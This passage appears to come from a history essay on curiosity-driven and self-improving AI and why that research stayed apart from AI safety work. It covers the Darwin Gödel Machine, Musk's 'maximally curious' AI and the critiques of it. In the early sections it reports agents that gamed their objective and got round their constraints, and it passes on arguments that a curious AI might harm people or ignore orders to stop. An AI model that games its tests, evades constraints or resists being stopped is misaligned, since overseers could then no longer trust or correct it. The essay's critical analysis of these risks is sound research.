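3. Have it study the records of its own test runs, propose an improvement and make that change to its own program.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems.
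5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model stays the same throughout, so the agent changes only the program around it. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole ones, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues report these success rates on two sets of programming problems:

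| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last three rows show that the agents' improvements carried over to other models and other problems, although the gain in the last row is small. The archive also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a version of the system that kept only its latest agent did worse overall.

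For safety, the researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, but safety played no part in deciding which agents survived. The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments, though they disclosed that an agent had gamed its objective in a separate test.

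These precautions suited an experiment on programming problems, but most of them restrict an agent's actions without controlling how it changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test doesn't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They suggest adding safety to the test, or giving the system a part that it can't modify and that can stop the rest.

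A successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search.

### Compression progress in 2026

A self-improving system that makes its own training material has to decide what is worth studying. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this a bottleneck in building such systems. Schmidhuber's earlier formula measures compression progress after the agent has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether an agent can predict that progress beforehand, and define interestingness as the progress the agent expects.

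Suppose a program searches for ever shorter descriptions of some data, using more and more complex models. Its best description shortens in sudden drops, each of which represents a discovery. Under two simple assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another drop is roughly

P ≈ 2^−(t − m)

where t is the complexity in bits that the search has reached and m is the complexity at which the last drop occurred. The formula leaves out a correction that depends on the length of the data. A gap of 3 bits gives a chance of about one in eight, and a gap of 10 bits about one in a thousand. The bits measure complexity, not time, and in the theory one more bit can require an astronomical amount of extra computing.

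In this theory, expected progress depends on how recent the last discovery was and hardly at all on its size. Many learning-progress methods instead favour the activity with the largest recent improvement. If short programs generated the data, the expected progress is about (k − t)(k − t − 1)/4 times what it would be if the data came from random typing, where k is the length of the best description so far. When k is 20 bits above t, the factor is 95.

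Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the theory by running about 2.5 billion short programs in three simple computing systems. The theory correctly predicted that the remaining progress would shrink as the time since the last discovery grew. This is good evidence about short programs, but the experiments included no learning agent.

The main text doesn't discuss safety. It argues that the cycle of learning and generating new material must be "fully autonomous" and can't rely on people to filter that material. It also questions whether language models trained on human writing can always judge what is interesting, because what people would want to learn next may not help a machine. Hughes and colleagues had given human observers priority partly for safety. The new paper cites their work but uses the machine's own progress as the standard, without addressing the safety argument. The omission is unsurprising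 in a theoretical paper, though Schmidhuber almost certainly knew of the concern.

Yudkowsky's encryption device is still a problem for this approach. In the paper, an object is most interesting when it lets the agent describe what it already knows more briefly, and each new key does this. Because the device's latest discovery is always recent, an agent that looks for recent progress would have good reason to keep returning to it.

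Schmidhuber's history of his own work, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), traces self-improving programs to his 1987 thesis and lists artificial curiosity among the ideas he combined with them. Its abstract covers algorithms and the need for self-improving hardware, but not safety.

In September 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to Sakana AI, while keeping his existing posts, and joined the work of its laboratory for self-improving AI. The announcement, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), uses the word "safely" once, about simulating the physical effects of actions before they happen. It doesn't mention alignment or human control. Sakana AI had disclosed more when it opened the laboratory that June. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the company's agents had found shortcuts around their constraints and that some self-modifications had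 passed tests but failed in use. The company called these failures the central engineering problem and promised "verifiable safeguards", but didn't describe any.

The magazine Foom reported a dispute over a 2026 workshop on self-improving AI whose proposal and website barely mentioned safety. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the research "completely wild and crazy". Mingchen Zhuge, an organiser from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, where Schmidhuber also works, agreed that the workshop could emphasise safety more clearly. Zhuge added that self-improvement was still at an early stage and that research on its safety would be welcome.

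### Clune's case for building it

Clune co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritise AI safety, and he has advised governments on AI risks. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the company expects its systems to improve "without human intervention". Another founder is Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on keeping human observers informed.

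In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune tells critics "I am one of you". He expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he wants people who care about safety to build it. He argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding its weaknesses automatically.

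The last reason has the most evidence behind it. Clune's colleagues have built systems that search for varied prompts to expose a model's failures, much as curiosity-driven red-teaming does. Finding a failure is necessary for fixing it but doesn't guarantee a fix.

The argument from inevitability is less convincing. Even if someone will build self-improving AI, another well-funded company could speed its arrival, leaving less time for safety research. Clune promises to put safety first and to expand safety work as the technology grows more powerful, but does not say under what circumstances the company would stop.

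## 2012–2026: The claim that a curious AI would protect people

Clune relies on careful developers to make self-improving AI safe. Schmidhuber and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, have suggested that curiosity itself would give advanced AI a reason not to harm people. Musk expects a curious AI to stay interested in people, while Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest in them and go elsewhere.

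### Schmidhuber's forecasts

Schmidhuber (2012) explained his compression-progress reward to a lay audience in a January talk in Lausanne, *When creative machines overtake man*. He predicted that within a few decades machines of this kind would have more computing power than human brains, and that a robot civilisation would presumably spread through the solar system. He advised his listeners to see humankind as "a stepping stone (not the last one)" towards greater complexity, and to be content with that role. He gave no reason to think that people would be safe. The blog post *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* criticises this attitude and also attributes it to Richard Sutton, who has called succession to AI "inevitable".

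In March 2015 Schmidhuber answered questions on Reddit, and FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* reproduces many of his replies. He guessed that there is "no lasting way of controlling" curious, creative systems much smarter than people. He was still optimistic, because he expected few conflicts between their goals and ours. He argued that people are mostly interested in other people, and goats in other goats, so very smart AIs would mostly be interested in one another. He added that people don't exterminate ants, "except for the few that invade our homes". He used the ants again in a 2017 interview with BCG, a consulting firm, to argue that nobody need fear superintelligent AI.

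Later that year, he added curiosity to the argument. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation, but would later prefer one another's company and emigrate to space. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018 that AIs would "lose interest" in life once they understood it, and that this would give people a kind of "protection through lack of interest" in the long run.

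An AI with no interest in people can still harm them by taking something they need. Schmidhuber answers that the rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much solar energy as Earth, so AIs would gain little by taking Earth. This is a fair point about AIs that already live in space. But he also expects trillions of competing AIs, and people would be safe only if every one that could reach Earth left it alone. He conceded to The Hindu that people have accidentally wiped out many species. He also does not explain why AIs would do no harm earlier, while they are still on Earth and trying to understand life completely.

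His recent statements put more weight on fascination. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) said that future AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, though only specialist "AI historians" would want all the details. When asked about losing control of AI, he saw little reason to worry. Metacast's description of its January 2025 interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), attributes to him the stronger view, in the programme's words, that AI scientists will be "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". It also describes the AIs as more interested in other AIs and in space.

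Schmidhuber says little in these interviews about how to align AI with people. He came closest in The Hindu, where he suggested teaching AIs values as parents teach children, by letting them explore and punishing them when they burn ants with a lens. He admitted that nobody could prove the AIs would always do the right thing, especially if they were smarter than their parents. In 2024 he argued instead that the market forces companies to make AI that customers think is good for them. This argument doesn't cover AIs that set their own goals, which he distinguished from AI tools in the same talk, because no customer would be choosing them. The website that published the transcript credits him with stressing the importance of "aligning AI goals with human values", but in the talk he uses the word "aligned" only for applications that serve the United Nations' development goals.

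### Musk's claim

Musk presented his version of the claim when he launched xAI in July 2023. Dang and Hu (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* that the company's purpose was to "understand the universe". Musk said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to make its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity" (quoted in TechCentral). He likewise considered Earth far more interesting than Mars.

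He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might switch to pursuing the opposite. He called curiosity the best idea he could come up with for AI safety.

Musk's later warnings were often about truth. *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI* (Perkins, 2024) reports that in May 2024 he said technology companies might put political correctness first, and that he still called this a "major concern" in September. He was more fatalistic about the risks in a July 2026 interview, reported in The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). In August he argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*,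 could not follow his reason.

*Speak of “Safety”, but Mean “Control”* (Huffman, December 2026) reposts a comment that praises Musk for saying "AI should be maximally truth-seeking". The commenter argues that truth-seeking leads to a world without cancer or poverty, in which people settle the solar system, and that politicians fear such an AI because it would expose their lies. The commenter doesn't explain why the AI itself would want to keep people alive. An AI can answer questions truthfully without any drive to explore, and a very curious AI might lie to people if lying helped it learn.

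### From interesting to safe

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A curious AI values interesting things.
2. People are interesting.
3. Therefore, a curious AI will preserve people.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because an AI that plans ahead has to choose between interesting things. Let L(π) be the amount that a purely curious AI expects to learn from plan π. It will leave people alive and free only if

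L(leave people alone) > L(π)

for every other plan π that it could carry out. If people are interesting, the left side is large, but it also has to be the largest. Musk compared humanity with its absence and Earth with a barren planet. He needed to compare them with the most informative thing an AI could do with the same matter and energy.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many of his objections describe ways an AI might learn more than it would by leaving people alone. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations that take few resources and no longer need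 real people. This last objection is the most damaging because people would fare badly even if the AI found them fascinating.

A curious AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of extremely contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Suppose an AI learns 100 units from human society in the first year, and the amount halves each year after that. It will never learn more than 200 units, however long people survive. If it could turn their cities into a laboratory that yields 10 units every year, it would learn more from the laboratory from the fifth year on. Schmidhuber accepts that interest fades, so he relies on AIs moving away.

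An AI may find something else more interesting than humans from the start. Alexander asks whether it would prefer intelligent lizard-people, and says he doesn't know. It might also be curious about the wrong features of people. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about humans and food culture the simplest, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. These examples are far-fetched, but Musk's argument fails if the AI would find even one such alternative more interesting than human society.

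Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise Musk's plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which come closest to a precise model of Musk's AI, also have no reason to value people except as a source of information.

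A LessWrong post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, notes that people usually want the truth because it helps them get something else, whereas a child who loves dinosaurs wants to learn about them for its own sake. Musk's argument requires an AI with the child's kind of curiosity, because an AI that studies people only to serve some other goal has no further use for them once it has learned enough to achieve that goal.

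### The best defence

Musk's claim becomes stronger when combined with Schmidhuber's point about resources. Schmidhuber told Fridman it was plausible that ours is the first civilisation to develop this far within hundreds of millions of light years. An AI that destroyed it might never find another, whereas barren rock is plentiful. People also keep inventing things, so what an AI could learn from them might not shrink every year as it does in the example above. And if an AI had the solar system's other resources, sparing Earth would mean giving up only about one part in two billion of the available sunlight. An AI that was unsure what it still had to learn would then have good reason to keep people around.

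This is a reasonable argument that a curious AI would not carelessly exterminate people, but a much weaker one that it would let them live well. An AI could preserve its source of information by keeping a small captive population, or perhaps detailed recordings of everyone's brain. The argument also assumes that the AI has already reached resources beyond Earth, so it offers little protection while the AI still needs the land, power and materials that people use.

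Alexander instead defends Musk's motives. He agrees that it is wrong to give AI the values of one group of people, partly because that could permanently end moral progress. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for keeping people safe. But by choosing curiosity, Musk would still be choosing a value for everyone else, and Alexander thinks the choice would be irreversible.

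### Getting an AI to be curious

All of this depends on developers being able to produce the curiosity they want. Alexander doubts they can, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that is rewarded whenever it acts curious. It discovers Maya cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it may have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may care only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world harder to know.

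Alexander predicts that most formal definitions of curiosity are satisfied better by some dull object than by anything people find interesting. Yudkowsky's encryption device is such an object for definitions based on compression progress. Another of Alexander's examples, an AI that replaces people with random noise, is a problem only for definitions that reward complexity or surprise. Schmidhuber had addressed that problem in 1991 by rewarding improvement in prediction.

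Alexander says that xAI faces the same difficulty as every other company, but that aiming for curiosity makes it worse. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office, so developers can find and fix its faults over several generations before any model is superintelligent. Curiosity has fewer everyday uses, so they would get less practice at this. Many researchers also hope that AI will help them solve alignment, but a maximally curious AI might find insects more interesting than that work. Finally, Alexander argues that if Musk ordered an obedient AI to be curious and it started cutting people open, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to listen.

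### Does xAI reward curiosity?

There is no good public evidence that xAI has trained its chatbot, Grok, with a curiosity reward like those Schmidhuber or Oudeyer designed. At the launch, Musk described the character he wanted the AI to have but gave no formula or training method. According to Tech Newsday's *Musk says xAI is on a quest to understand the universe* (2023), the company's website described its engineers as focused on large language models, deep learning and neural networks. xAI could have used such a reward privately, since other researchers have added novelty bonuses to language model training. However, those bonuses encourage varied answers and would not by themselves give a model the goal of understanding the universe.

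Most of what is publicly known about xAI's attempts to shape Grok concerns instructions and training data. In 2025 the company told Grok, in the standing instructions that precede each conversation, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". When new instructions didn't solve the problem, he blamed the underlying model and proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data.

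Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as proof that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. It is good evidence that a short instruction can have unintended effects, but much weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned political opinions and no one had made learning the main goal of Grok. "Maximally curious" is therefore best understood as describing the AI Musk hoped to build, and Grok's behaviour so far hasn't tested whether such an AI would protect people.

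## Why the two fields stayed largely apart

When Musk and his critics argued about whether curiosity could make AI safe, researchers had already been building curious machines for 33 years. Few of these researchers had used or contributed to safety research, and most safety researchers had taken little notice of their work. Several explanations are plausible, but none fits everyone involved.

### How unusual the separation was

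Before 2016, curiosity researchers behaved much like their colleagues, so their distance from AI safety needs little special explanation. Birhane and colleagues found almost no discussion of harm in influential machine learning papers, whatever the topic. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which describes the same study, notes that researchers write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers from their own community. A researcher who worried about dangerous AI would have gained little by mentioning that worry in a paper on exploration bonuses.

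*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The surveys defined safety differently, which may account for part of the rise.

People trying to build artificial general intelligence had more reason than most to think about its dangers, so they make a better comparison. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 such projects and looked for public statements about safety. Eighteen projects had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, 4 dismissed it, and 38 had no identifiable position. The updated figures for 2017 were similar: 39 of 70 projects had no identifiable position. Some of these groups may have discussed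 safety privately, but public silence was common even among people trying to build general intelligence.

Most curiosity research took place in universities and public institutes, where researchers may have been less likely to discuss safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to work on safety. The gap was small by 2020, when 5 of 13 purely academic projects at least acknowledged the issue, compared with 19 of 42 purely corporate ones.

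Schmidhuber probably had more contact with safety researchers than most machine learning researchers did at the time. Yudkowsky had challenged him in person by 2009, and in 2011 Schmidhuber helped edit the conference volume that contained Yudkowsky's argument against simple goals.

### Machines too weak to seem dangerous

Curiosity researchers may have been silent about danger because their machines, such as a robot dog that could not walk, were too weak to be dangerous. If so, they should have begun to discuss danger as their machines improved, and those who expected powerful machines soonest should have discussed it first.

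Some researchers did become more concerned about safety as their machines improved. Roboticists turned to alignment in the 2020s, as they tried to move open-ended robots out of the laboratory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine team took precautions with agents that could rewrite their own code. But interest in safety was rising throughout machine learning in these years, so better machines may not have caused this concern.

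Schmidhuber doesn't fit this explanation, because he expected far more capable machines within decades and still gave harm only a few sentences.

The weakness of their machines better explains why curiosity researchers who thought mainly about the machine in front of them paid little attention to AI safety. The iCub team dealt carefully with the danger their robot did pose, which was that it might hit something. Safety researchers may have lost interest in curiosity research because they were thinking about more capable machines. Omohundro and Yudkowsky were concerned with machines that could plan and improve themselves, and they would have learned little about those from a robot learning to bite a toy.

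### Two meanings of "control" and "safety"

Confusion over the word "control" does not explain much of the separation. Curiosity researchers usually used the word to mean control of the environment, so they might have assumed that work on control already covered safety, or safety researchers might have searched for the word and given up on the results. But Polani had studied environment control for more than a decade when he and Salge proposed measuring a person's influence over a robot, and they gave the two quantities separate names. Amodei and colleagues also understood empowerment well enough to explain why penalising it would fail.

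The word "safety" has caused a clearer misunderstanding, one that made the two fields look closer than they were. Fitzgerald and colleagues placed FLOWERS, the French laboratory that Oudeyer leads with David Filliat, in their highest category of engagement, reserved for dedicated work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Their evidence was a 2011 paper on safety in interactions between people and robots, a subject the category was not meant to cover.

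### Independence as the aim

Developmental roboticists wanted machines to become independent, and some made independence part of their definitions. Colas and colleagues write that agents whose goals all come from outside can't be considered autotelic, although their survey includes some of these agents for their useful mechanisms. The definition therefore excludes agents that do only what people ask.

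When curiosity researchers worried that an agent might not do what people wanted, they usually proposed to teach it better. Weng's robot had "good" and "bad" buttons, and GANGSTR had a tutor. If a robot is like a child, it makes sense to teach it rather than to build an off switch.

In their funding proposals, curiosity researchers also presented robots' independence as a way to prepare them for assigned tasks. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the robots in IM-CLeVeR, a project coordinated by Baldassarre, would first learn "like children at play" and then use their skills for "externally-assigned tasks". People would give up control while the robots learned and regain it when they had tasks to assign.

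The description does not explain why a robot that had been following its own interests would switch to somebody else's. This hardly mattered for the robots of 2009, because engineers could change the reward and restart the program, but it matters for a robot that can foresee the change and has a reason to prevent it. The roboticists' plan assumed that robots would cooperate, and safety researchers worried that they might stop cooperating.

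Roboticists have since begun working on alignment while still valuing independence. Van Lier and colleagues call the ability to decide and act alone both the most promising and the most dangerous feature of autonomous systems. In their view, one strength of value alignment is that it redirects a robot's autonomy instead of reducing it. Valuing independence was therefore compatible with an interest in safety, though it may have delayed that interest among roboticists.

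This is the best explanation for why developmental robotics stayed largely apart from AI safety, because its researchers stated the aim and built their methods around it. It explains much less about deep reinforcement learning, where most researchers wanted curiosity to help agents win games.

### Money

The two fields had different funders, and safety researchers had very little money until 2015. In January of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes AI safety as a "nascent field" at this point.

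The resulting awards went to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000. Two years later it made much larger grants of its own, listed in *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Date | Source of money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | European Commission | IM-CLeVeR, at seven institutions | €5.9 million |
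| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 teams working on safety and related subjects | about $7 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |

IM-CLeVeR, a single European project on curious robots, received nearly as much as all 37 teams funded in 2015 under what the institute called a first-of-its-kind programme. Its partners received about €840,000 each on average, while the 2015 awards averaged about $190,000. A roboticist in 2010 could build a career on intrinsic motivation but would have found few grants for studying its dangers.

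The EU continued to fund this line of work. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* describes GOAL-Robots, a successor to IM-CLeVeR that Baldassarre also coordinated, with partners in Paris, Frankfurt and Darmstadt. Another EU project, PILLAR-Robots, then produced much of the research on purpose and acceptable misalignment, so the roboticists took up alignment without moving to a safety funder.

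The curiosity side was not completely separate from AI safety either. About €1 million of IM-CLeVeR's budget went to a parent university of IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute. Bas Steunebrink, who co-founded the company NNAISENSE with Schmidhuber, proposed a safety project to the Future of Life Institute. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded NNAISENSE as acknowledging safety because of this proposal, though it is evidence about Steunebrink, not Schmidhuber.

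OpenAI provides the best test of whether money was decisive. A year after Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, OpenAI researchers published the two curiosity papers that do not cite *Concrete Problems*, although three of their colleagues had helped write it. A safety funder and a shared employer were not enough to make the researchers connect the subjects in print.

### Conferences and journals

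By 2009, developmental robotics already had an established place to meet and publish. Schmidhuber was in New York for the Singularity Summit that October. A month later, developmental roboticists met in Venice for the ninth international conference on Epigenetic Robotics, the study of how robots develop through experience. Oudeyer co-edited the proceedings, according to the publication record for *The IM-CLeVeR Project* (2009).

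Safety researchers had nothing similar. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that they still had no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their subject. Because much of the newest work appears in preprints and blog posts, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to collect safety papers. A roboticist who wanted to follow AI safety in 2010 would have needed to know which websites to read.

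The conferences on artificial general intelligence were an exception. Omohundro presented his argument about AI drives at the first one, in 2008. At the second, in early 2009, Schmidhuber gave the keynote, which included artificial curiosity, and Hutter presented two papers. An attendee guessed in a blog post, *AGI 2009 Conference* (2009), that about 100 people were there. In a group that small, people interested in curiosity probably met people interested in the dangers of AI.

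These meetings seem to have helped. The same conference series published Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box. But the developmental roboticists mostly met elsewhere, and they took the longest to write about human control. Separate venues therefore explain part of the pattern, particularly before 2015.

### A measured divide between safety and ethics

Researchers have measured a similar separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 people.

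Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper scoring 1 counts as purely safety, one scoring 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. They then classified researchers in the same way and mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

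In a study of co-authorship, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random. This is good evidence of a real gap between the two fields, though not a huge one.

The paper's claim that a few people hold the fields together is weaker. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having far more co-authors than everyone else. (The abstract says 5% of papers account for most of the bridging, but the results concern 5% of researchers.) Also, 51% of the people in the network had a mixed score, meaning they had used terms from both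 fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of papers instead. They collected 3,555 safety and ethics papers and retrieved the full text of 3,536. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each of these engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so the figure includes papers for which the other field was irrelevant.

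Both studies apply to curiosity research only by analogy. Safety and ethics researchers compete over which harms deserve attention, while curiosity researchers were mostly trying to make machines learn. Roytburg and Miller's data begin 30 years after Schmidhuber's first curious agents and include no specialist robotics conference. Co-authorship also doesn't show who read whose work. Still, their main finding, that safety and ethics researchers often stayed apart even though they published at the same conferences, makes the OpenAI case less surprising.

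Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data cannot establish this, because researchers interested in different questions would also tend to have different co-authors.

### Citations between curiosity and safety

Citation counts would be more direct evidence, especially the number of safety papers that cite Colas and colleagues' 2022 journal survey and the number of curiosity papers that cite *Concrete Problems*. Neither of the two large studies includes these counts or treats curiosity research as a separate field, so neither shows how often the two fields cite each other.

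Individual reference lists give a rougher picture. Omohundro's 2008 paper cites no curiosity research, and the Hertfordshire group's 2013 survey of empowerment cites no AI safety research. *Concrete Problems* cites some curiosity research. The Go-Explore papers cite *Concrete Problems*, but the main curiosity papers of 2017 and 2018 do not. *Acceptable Misalignment* cites both Colas and colleagues' survey and Gabriel's work on alignment.

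These prominent works show that the separation was uneven. By 2016 safety researchers knew about some curiosity research, but the research they cited came more from deep learning and information theory than from robotics. Because the works aren't a random sample, they can't show how common such citations were.

### Curiosity as an example of a bad goal

Yudkowsky used compression progress to show how a simple goal could go wrong, and Alexander later did much the same with Musk's version of curiosity. Both needed only a short description of the goal, so they could ignore how a working robot chose what to practise and whether its designers had dealt with noise.

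This may have discouraged safety researchers from reading further. Yudkowsky's example of the encryption device is an objection to an agent that plans ahead to maximise a single reward, but the Sony dog looked one step ahead, and CURIOUS only chose which kind of goal to practise next. A reader who knew curiosity only from Yudkowsky's example could reasonably have thought the idea was not worth pursuing, and would have missed the questions these other designs raise about who chooses an agent's goals.

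The explanation fits Yudkowsky and people influenced by him, but not safety research as a whole. Amodei and colleagues considered using simulated worlds from an intrinsic motivation paper as safety tests. Others tried to make human empowerment a goal for helpful machines. The criticism also led to direct contact at least once, when Looks discussed Rayhawk's version of it with Schmidhuber.

### The turn to human feedback

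Language models gave safety researchers many other problems to work on. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) begins its review of methods with learning from feedback, in which a system improves by using people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers aligning chatbots had little immediate need for research on playful exploration in robots.

But this cannot have caused the separation, because the fields were already apart in 2010, when language models had no important place in safety research. The fields came closer together in the 2020s, just as language models were becoming dominant. Safety researchers also kept studying other kinds of agent. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters in the alignment literature. One cluster, separate from the one that includes language models, covers agents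 that act in real or simulated environments, usually after reinforcement learning.

Curiosity researchers moved to language models too, and in red-teaming the two fields found a shared problem.

A larger reason is that safety researchers were already looking to people as the source of a machine's goals before they worked on chatbots. Three projects in the 2015 grant programme were about learning people's preferences by watching them. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the next year, proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have done if involved.

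Curiosity researchers were working on almost the opposite problem from safety researchers. They wanted to know how a machine could keep learning when nobody told it what was good. Progress on one problem did not obviously help with the other. Research on purpose and teachable agents brought the two problems together, because those researchers wanted agents that explored by themselves and also took account of what people wanted.

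### Who and what crossed over

Quite a few people worked on both subjects, and most of those who can be traced moved from exploration or general theories of intelligence to safety. Legg, Orseau and Leike came from Hutter's circle. Adrien Ecoffet worked on Go-Explore and later co-wrote alignment research with Leike, which is cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Clune and Santucci came to safety from open-ended learning.

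Mathematical ideas crossed most easily between the two fields. A safety researcher could take the formula for empowerment, replace the robot's actions with a person's, and test the result on a small grid without building a robot. Learning progress was harder to reuse because its definition doesn't include a person unless someone adds one.
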